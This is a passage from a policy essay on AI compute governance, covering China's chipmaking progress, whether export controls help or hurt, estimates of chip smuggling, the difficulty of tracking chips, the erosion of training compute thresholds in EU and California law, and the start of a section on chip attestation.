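China is trying to build both DUV and EUV machines. Patel is confident that it will have DUV machines made entirely from Chinese parts by 2030. Its lithography companies still buy some lenses, and some of the stages that hold and move the wafer, from Japan. He guesses that China could make about 100 DUV machines a year in 2030, though he calls this a shot in the dark. ASML already makes hundreds a year.

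He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to manufacture many. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, then took five to seven years to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for mass production. If China had a working machine in 2030 and took equally long, its fabs would begin using EUV in volume between 2035 and 2037. China may go faster because it knows the approach works, but it also has to find or create suppliers for parts that ASML buys abroad. Epoch likewise expects no significant production of advanced Chinese lithography machines before 2030.

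Even without EUV, a Chinese DUV industry would give Beijing a supply of 7 nm-class chips that no foreign government could interrupt, though each might perform far worse than Nvidia's. The allies could then no longer limit how many chips China made, although ASML's monopoly on EUV would still limit their performance.

### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

Critics say export controls forced China to build the industry the controls were meant to hold back. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the controls promoted self-reliance and pushed Chinese companies to make AI progress depend less on the amount of hardware. Foreign Policy In Focus's *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) points to China's chipmaking equipment manufacturers, which have matured far faster than seemed plausible a few years ago.

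A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. If it can't buy them, it has to use Huawei's Ascend chips, find their faults and help Huawei fix them. Nvidia improved its own software through the same kind of feedback from leading AI companies. Epoch thinks this process could make Huawei's chips better than their specifications suggest, but says it is still at an early stage.

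Supporters of controls reply that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made this case against exporting the B30A, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. It argued that American sales wouldn't reduce Huawei's production, because equipment controls already keep the company from making enough chips, and that Beijing would probably create demand for Chinese chips in any case. Huawei acknowledged in September that it couldn't keep up with demand, which supports their case.

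The two sides are partly discussing different policies. A ban on selling chips to China could speed up Chinese production because it creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines could slow it down by making those customers harder to serve. Both effects can occur when both bans are in force. For the next few years, extra customers will do little to increase Huawei's output, because HBM, not demand, limits how many chips it can make. Their money and feedback could still matter later, because investors are more willing to pay for fabs that have guaranteed buyers.

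Both sides also use evidence that proves less than it seems to. David Feith argues in a piece published by the Hudson Institute that Chinese chips are falling further behind, thanks in significant part to the controls. But the gap would widen whenever Nvidia improved faster than Huawei, with or without controls. Likewise, the growth of Chinese toolmakers doesn't show that the controls spurred it, since Beijing made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years before the American restrictions of 2022.

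Comparing tools would be more informative. If controls speed up self-reliance, Chinese toolmakers should be gaining ground fastest in the steps where foreign machines are restricted. Bonding equipment is a useful comparison because it is mostly uncontrolled. So far Chinese companies have bought more of it from Besi, although the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026. Access to foreign bonders seems to be helping China make advanced chips sooner, while leaving Chinese toolmakers with a smaller market. Controls may well delay China's advanced chips but help its toolmakers.

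Huawei's output in 2027 will be another test. Epoch's model implies that once the foreign HBM is gone, Huawei can make only as many chips with HBM as the memory supply from CXMT, its smaller rival XMC and smugglers allows. If Huawei ships far more than that and teardowns find Chinese memory inside, domestic suppliers will have grown faster than supporters of controls expect. If output stalls while customers wait, the controls are working as intended. A change in sales policy could also provide evidence, but Nvidia's brief H200 sales in 2026 were too small to show whether competition would make Huawei invest less.

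CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls should be judged by the compute gap between the United States and China, because they were meant to slow China's AI rather than its chip industry. On that measure, they have probably helped the United States so far. HBM shortages limit how many chips Huawei can make, and the lack of EUV limits how advanced they are. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), also from CSIS, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in domestic innovation.

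The effect of controls on finished chips depends on how fast China's own production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares American compute with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. If China's chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute in 2030 under strict enforcement, and 5 times as much under a looser policy that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. If production grows quickly, the ratios would be 5 and 3. Strict enforcement would therefore multiply the American lead by 3.4 if Chinese production grows slowly, but by only 1.7 if it grows quickly.

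Patel doesn't say when China could outproduce the United States and its allies. He is optimistic about Chinese manufacturing over the next five to ten years and thinks China might have a fully domestic supply chain by 2030, but he considers forecasts for 2035 too uncertain to be useful. His answer depends on how soon AI pays off. If American AI companies keep turning compute into rapidly growing revenue, they can pay for more compute, and China, which hasn't built on that scale, falls further behind. If returns are disappointing or the most important advances take until the mid-2030s, China has time to finish its own supply chain and outgrow everyone else's. ICLE, a law and economics research center, quotes him as expecting the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI has a major effect sooner.

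## Can governments keep track of many times more chips?

A US government registry could include chips made by TSMC, but it would never include those made by Huawei. It would be far easier for officials to record TSMC's chips at the factory than to locate them after they are sold.

### New chips and chips already sold

Barnett argues that the supply chain is so concentrated that inspectors could cover new production by watching a small number of sites. They could also check suppliers' records against each other. For example, a B200 needs eight stacks of HBM, so a packaging plant that took in eight million stacks for B200s should have produced about a million chips, and it would have to explain a report of 900,000. This would no longer work if AI chips could be made without huge fabs, but Barnett thinks that is unlikely soon, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades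 to mature.

Chips already sold could be almost anywhere. Smuggled ones are the hardest to find because they may leave none of the financial and shipping records that investigators rely on. States that refuse to cooperate may hold many chips, and a government that expects a ban on large training runs has a reason to stockpile chips before the ban starts. Armed forces may keep inspectors out of military data centers. A government that has honestly counted every chip on its territory must still convince its rivals that the count is complete.

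Barnett rates losing track of existing chips and losing track of new production as equally "difficult" to reverse. He considers both harder to undo than a failure of monitoring equipment, which he calls reversible, but easier than algorithmic progress, which he calls "almost impossible" to undo. He fears that wide proliferation might be irreversible, especially for chips already sold. He thinks chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover, given enough political will. That seems right, since a government that hid 50,000 chips knows where they are, but there may be nobody who knows where 50,000 chips went after hundreds of resellers handled them.

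*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which officials first establish where each chip is, either by watching the fabs or by inspecting the stocks that owners declare, and then make sure it stays there. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, but chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because hidden sites may be hard to detect and partly because several small sites may be able to work as one.

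### Who holds the chips now

About 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's database of chip imports. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

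Epoch estimated these shares mainly from customs records, relying on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. If Intel is now packaging AI chips in Malaysia, as analysts suspect, the method will become less reliable. Trade data can also badly misrepresent where chips end up. AEI, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, yet in official figures for 2023 the US share of world chip imports was only 3%. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside finished products.

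Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25%, or five million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had just over 5%.

That 5% excludes smuggled chips, which may explain much of the difference from the 10% in the import data. Five percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then is one million, and adding Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones would raise China's share to about 8%. The two databases also cover different periods, so their figures wouldn't match exactly anyway.

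Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists other gaps in the ownership figures. They don't show which country a chip is in, and they put a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other". They usually count a chip when its maker delivers it, sometimes to a server assembler rather than the final owner. They leave out unsold stock. Nvidia's reported 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 would have been enough for seven training runs of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although Nvidia presumably knew where they were.

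Researchers can use satellite images and building permits to locate chips, but they haven't yet located most of them this way. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. By September 2026, Epoch AI's newer database covered about 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. Coverage is worse in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for the country as lower bounds. A government could get more complete data by ordering chipmakers and cloud companies to hand over their records, but only where it has jurisdiction.

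The largest owners and the largest data center hold growing shares of the world's AI compute. The five largest American owners had 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's total stock.

The number of chips outside those five companies is also growing, and that number matters more than the share for catching a secret training run. Everyone else's share of the compute fell from 37% to 29%, but the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone. Even if the whole fall had happened that year, holdings outside the five would have more than doubled (3 × 29/37 ≈ 2.4). Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly.

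### How many chips do smugglers move?

The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock of compute and a third of China's.

Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways. They began with public allegations that smugglers had diverted chips from legal supply chains, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

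They also estimated sales on China's gray market by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sold. For 2024 they used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Their median estimate, including chips that buyers import without a dealer, was 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods offers only limited reassurance, because both depend on guesses about activity that people are trying to hide. Other estimates aren't independent either. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch used parts of that calculation for its gray-market estimate, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

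Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs agencies' figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought, plus 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions in the other estimates, so public documents probably reveal very little of the smuggling.

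Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch's list of allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion of servers, containing about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, but it also alleges that the front company diverted most of what it ordered. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

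The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials are scrutinizing. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch says it is possible that none of them went to China. By comparison, a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s.

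Once chips leave the United States or Taiwan, American investigators need help from other governments. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington asked his country in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Taiwan was considering rules that would let prosecutors treat the diversion of AI servers to China as a crime. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the two governments were also investigating smuggling through third countries.

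### How many chips can governments afford to lose?

Suppose a large training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the high end of Barnett's range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million in January 2026. If governments lost track of 0.67% of that stock (100,000 ÷ 15 million), there would be enough for one secret run. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 101 million after two years, and losing track of 0.1% would be enough.

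A registry that covered only new chips would include 85% of the world's compute after two years. But the other 15% would be the original 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for 150 such runs if none had worn out. Governments would therefore have to inventory existing chips as well.

By this measure, too many chips are already missing. Epoch's central estimate is that enough chips have been smuggled for six runs, and its low estimate is enough for almost three. Measured in H100-equivalents, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, keeping pace with the world's stock of chips. Epoch thinks smuggling may slow because several large operations were recently disrupted.

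Of the calculation's several assumptions, the size of the stock matters least. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million may have been running. Any figure from 12 to 20 million gives a starting threshold between 0.5% and 0.8%.

A registry's paperwork may also grow much more slowly than total compute, because the registry counts chips and newer chips are more powerful. But each missing chip matters more, because a secret project that needs 100,000 H100s could use about 44,000 B200s instead.

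Someone would also have to assemble the missing chips into a cluster before using them for a large training run. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 300 per order, collecting 100,000 would take more than 330 orders, and the buyer might end up with several incompatible chip models. Many smuggled chips are probably spread among companies and universities that use them for their own work. A government could requisition them, though it would have trouble doing so secretly, but a criminal group couldn't. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are more worrying because each allegedly involved a single channel supplying enough compute for a large training run.

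The project would then need power and fast connections between the chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, a data center with 700,000 H100-equivalents has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so 100,000 would need roughly 160 megawatts. That is close to the estimated power of Huawei's three operating buildings at Horinger, which researchers could study by looking at the buildings' rooftop cooling equipment. But if the chips were split across 20 sites of 5,000, each site would need only about 8 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites, if distributed training lets those sites work together.

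A developer willing to wait longer could also use fewer chips. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 39 days, while 20,000 would take 195 days. Inspectors may then have to find a smaller cluster before it finishes.

The result depends most on the assumption that the size of a large training run stays the same. But training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's stock of chips. The table shows the share of chips a secret project would need under different assumptions.

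| Date and size of run | World stock, H100-equivalents | Needed for one run | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 100,000 | 0.67% |
| Two years later, run stays the same size | 101 million | 100,000 | 0.10% |
| Two years later, run grows as fast as the stock | 101 million | 676,000 | 0.67% |
| Two years later, run grows fivefold a year | 101 million | 2.5 million | 2.5% |

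The last row probably overstates the chips needed, because developers can also increase training compute by running chips for longer or using them more efficiently. Frontier training runs also cannot grow faster than the world's stock of chips forever. Epoch expects that the leading developers could be using most of the world's compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as the total.

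Tracking could become easier if governments only want to stop a secret project from matching the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A secret project with 100,000 would have nearly matched OpenAI at the first date but been far behind at the second. But Barnett is concerned with a fixed level of capability, so the second row applies, and algorithmic progress would lower even that 0.1%. He therefore has good reason to want tight tracking before the stock of chips grows much further.

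### Renting compute instead of selling chips

Barnett proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use cloud services instead. A university or startup could still rent the compute it needed, while the chips stayed in a few large data centers that inspectors could check. He would also require new chips to verify their own location.

Barnett's proposal would do little about the biggest alleged smuggling cases. Megaspeed was itself a cloud company, and the front company in the Super Micro case bought chips on an enormous scale, so neither looked like a small buyer. Governments would also have to check who owns the large buyers and count their chips after delivery, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's sites. The proposal would do more to slow the legal spread of chips to thousands of owners, each of whom might later resell them, lose track of them or refuse an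 inspection.

This recommendation would strengthen companies that are already powerful, though Barnett describes the drawbacks of his recommendations as relatively small. Five of these companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and all but Meta rent out much of theirs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so a startup that couldn't buy chips might have to rent from a competitor, which would set the price and could decide who got scarce capacity first.

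Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and they may have to rent it from competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly a large premium, to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from the company behind Grok, a rival model. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. They are big enough that a limit on small buyers might not affect them, but it would keep smaller companies from doing the same. Regulators could require cloud providers to serve competitors on equal terms, but they would then have to police prices and waiting lists as well as chips.

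The loss of national autonomy from renting compute may be harder to reduce. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). In a dispute with Washington, a country that rents compute could lose access the same day, while one that owns chips could keep using them. The power to cut off access makes renting attractive to a government that wants control, but unattractive to other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Governments that agree will be reluctant to depend on another country's data centers.

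Building the data center locally would only partly help. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a foreign-owned facility doesn't by itself give a government control over it. The host could seize the building or cut off its electricity, but the foreign owner may still control the software and the supply of replacement chips.

A less restrictive rule could limit the number of sites instead of the number of owners. Small countries and groups of universities could buy chips if they kept them together in a large shared data center and accepted regular inspections. They would keep their chips if a dispute arose, and inspectors would have few extra places to visit. But more governments would have to agree to the inspections, and a government that bought its own chips to avoid foreign control may not want foreign inspectors counting them.

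## Do training compute thresholds still work when compute is cheap?

A government that can't find every chip can still regulate how developers use their chips, for instance by setting a training compute threshold. Developers can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, so they know before training whether the rules will cover them. A rule based on a model's capabilities lacks this advantage, because developers can't test those capabilities until they have trained the model.

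Ansari points out that lawmakers who set a threshold assume that someone can reliably measure training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the technology advances. Cheap compute doesn't affect the first assumption, since operations are equally easy to count at any price. The other two can fail because a threshold may come to cover many low-risk models or miss high-risk ones.

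### Current thresholds and proposals

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and its rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, writes that the number was based on the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but as of April the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

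California's threshold is ten times higher. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections, for instance by raising the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

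Anthropic, which supported California's law, has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers fall to 10^25. Barnett does not specify a threshold for an international ban, but says it would have to fall if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviews releases from companies with enough hardware, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. It then searches benchmark results for lesser-known models that match the scores of older ones above the threshold. This search becomes less reliable as small models improve, because a high score no longer implies a large training run.

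Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. The first that Epoch believed had passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Its median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high) and 235 by 2030 (61 and 528). A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

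The projections for 10^26 may be too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figures include training done after a model's initial training. A reply to the post noted that the largest Claude models could still be above 10^26.

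California's threshold therefore misses some of the models it was presumably meant to cover. McCandlish said the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they relied on the threshold alone.

Other companies may use far more compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If both men are right, frontier models can differ more than tenfold in training compute, so compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

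### Three causes of erosion

Cheaper compute makes a training run of a given size affordable to more developers. More models then pass the threshold, although a model at the threshold is no more capable than before. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of hardware affects its projected number of models above the threshold much less than investment does. It expected spending on the largest training run to grow about threefold a year and the run's compute to grow 4.6-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for better hardware and longer runs combined. But spending can grow that fast only if there are enough chips to buy, so expanding production affects the number of models more than it would through lower prices alone.

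Algorithmic progress causes the opposite problem. As developers improve model designs and training methods, they need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model can fall below a threshold that would once have covered it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the factor at 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold a year, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because there were so few examples.

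The rate of algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10^16 operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. Hardware improved about 32-fold over a decade under Moore's law, so at that scale it contributed more than algorithms did. Legal thresholds are at least a billion times higher, so the faster rate is more relevant to them. However, most of the gain at large scale came from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data, which makes future gains hard to project.

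Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others, so the connections between sites can be much slower than those inside a data center. An honest developer would report the same number of operations either way, but inspectors would have more trouble detecting the run. The US order revoked in 2025 also made cloud companies report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 H100s, so 20 linked sites with 5,000 each would each be far below the limit.

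Plentiful chips make small sites easier to equip, but the techniques for linking those sites are software, which AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish. Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites. He warns that monitoring smaller clusters would be more difficult and intrusive, and that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic.

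### Three years of erosion

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations and costs $100 million, and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, close to the pace of Moore's law. After three years, the same run would cost $39 million ($100 million / 1.37³).

If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 3 each year, the bottom of Barnett's range, the requirement would fall 27-fold over three years. A model that once took 10^26 operations to train would then take 3.7 × 10^24, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. If compute also became cheaper, training the model would cost about $1.4 million.

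Cheaper compute halves the cost about 1.4 times, and algorithmic progress halves it another 4.8 times, so cheaper compute accounts for 22% of the halvings. The share from cheaper compute is smaller if algorithms improve faster.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Operations needed after three years | Cost after three years | Share of the fall due to cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.4 million | 22% |
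| 10 times | 10^23 | $39,000 | 12% |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | $180 | 7% |

The last row is hard to believe, because a single H100 could perform that many operations in under three weeks. Progress probably can't continue at 60-fold a year for three years.

Chip supply matters more to a developer who has money but can't get chips. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Three years at that rate would multiply it by 17.6. Combined with a 27-fold gain from better algorithms, the world could then train about 475 times as many models of the original capability. By the same method, chip supply would account for nearly half of that increase, or 29% if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

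However, the number and price of chips do not affect whether a given model is above the threshold. A model that takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations is below 10^25 whether a chip costs $30,000 or $300. More chips would let more developers train a given model, but only algorithmic progress could bring it below the threshold.

Compute also didn't get cheaper for every buyer in 2026. At the $2.40 an hour that some developers paid for H100s during the shortage, a run of 10^26 operations, or about 94 million H100-hours, would cost $225 million. At the owner's estimated cost of $1.40 an hour, it would cost $131 million. The difference equals about 20 months of price-performance gains. When the shortage ends, rents could therefore fall faster than the long-term trend, and more developers could afford to cross the threshold.

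### More copies, running for longer

A training threshold doesn't count the operations a developer uses to run a finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 GPUs and then runs it on the same chips. If each copy needs eight GPUs, the developer can run 12,500 copies at once. With ten times as many chips, it could run 125,000 copies without changing the model's training compute.

Newer chips increase the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, faster than they increase total compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold.

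Plentiful chips also let each copy work for longer. Many current models solve harder problems when they have more time to reason, so a model that seemed harmless in a short test might be dangerous with much more inference compute. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if longer reasoning gave models dangerous capabilities. But if those capabilities required a lot of compute, they might be possible only in large clusters that inspectors were already watching.

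Inference could also speed up algorithmic progress, because AI models can do AI research. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as models take over more of this work, even if training runs don't grow much, IT之家 reports. Some algorithmic progress would then result from having enough chips to run many models as researchers, so the 22% in the example would understate how much chip supply contributes.

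### Raising or lowering the threshold

A government that mainly wants to watch the leading developers could raise its threshold as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A rule covering those models would be much easier to administer than one covering everything above 10^26 FLOP. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

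Raising the threshold would be a mistake for a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, while in the example the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 27-fold. After three years, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models would be about 3,400 times (125 × 27) the compute needed for the capability it was meant to cover.

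Anthropic's proposal to cut the threshold to 10^25 would offset about two years of algorithmic progress if training efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold. It would also roughly double the number of models forecast to be covered by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. Sacks objects that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded companies an advantage. Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, which answers much of that objection. McCandlish also expects the proposal to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their figures.

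Governments may struggle to adjust thresholds quickly enough. In its analysis, the California State Assembly notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a frontier model. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation. If the appropriate threshold falls threefold each year, a one-year delay leaves the legal threshold three times too high.

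### Rules based on size or capability

Thresholds based on a developer's size don't weaken as algorithms improve. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several alongside a training run of more than 10^26 operations. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI employees. But size thresholds miss small companies with efficient methods and do nothing about criminal groups. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might require another law.

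Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed measure under which a new state commission would set a capability threshold for companies above a certain size. Testing addresses the danger more directly than counting operations, but Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are hard to translate into risk levels. For an international ban, a test after training would also come too late, because inspectors couldn't verify that the developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

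OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so the measure captures some of the algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

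Governments could also limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think a state legislature could adopt such a limit early in 2027. The limit would restrict the experiments behind algorithmic progress, including those that AI models run themselves, but regulators would have to know how a company used all its chips. California may also rely less on thresholds in future. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

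### Thresholds as a first filter

Regulators can still use training compute to decide which models to examine first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* endorses this use, because compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs. The EU's rule partly works this way, since passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk.

If crossing a compute threshold only triggers a cheap test, the threshold can include many harmless models at little cost. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because regulators may never look at it again. The threshold should therefore be low and keep falling, and regulators could use the developer's size and the model's test results to decide who faces the more expensive duties.

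This approach helps less with an international ban, because a secret project won't submit its model for testing. Governments would have to keep lowering both the training limit and the size of cluster that anyone may run unmonitored. Barnett thinks restricting AI research could slow this process, but warns that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer GPU might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

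## Can controls built into chips make up for lost leverage?

An export license does little to control a chip once the first buyer resells it. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms hope to keep some control after the sale by building chips with features that help prove where they are or limit what they can do.

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware, from site inspections to remote off-switches, as currently deployable, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. Most of the mature methods gather information or rely on ordinary administration. Restrictions built into chips are mostly still proposals.

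### How the mechanisms work

All of these mechanisms need a reliable way to tell which chip is responding. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. It can then use the key to sign a report on the firmware and settings it is running, a process called attestation. Only that chip can produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

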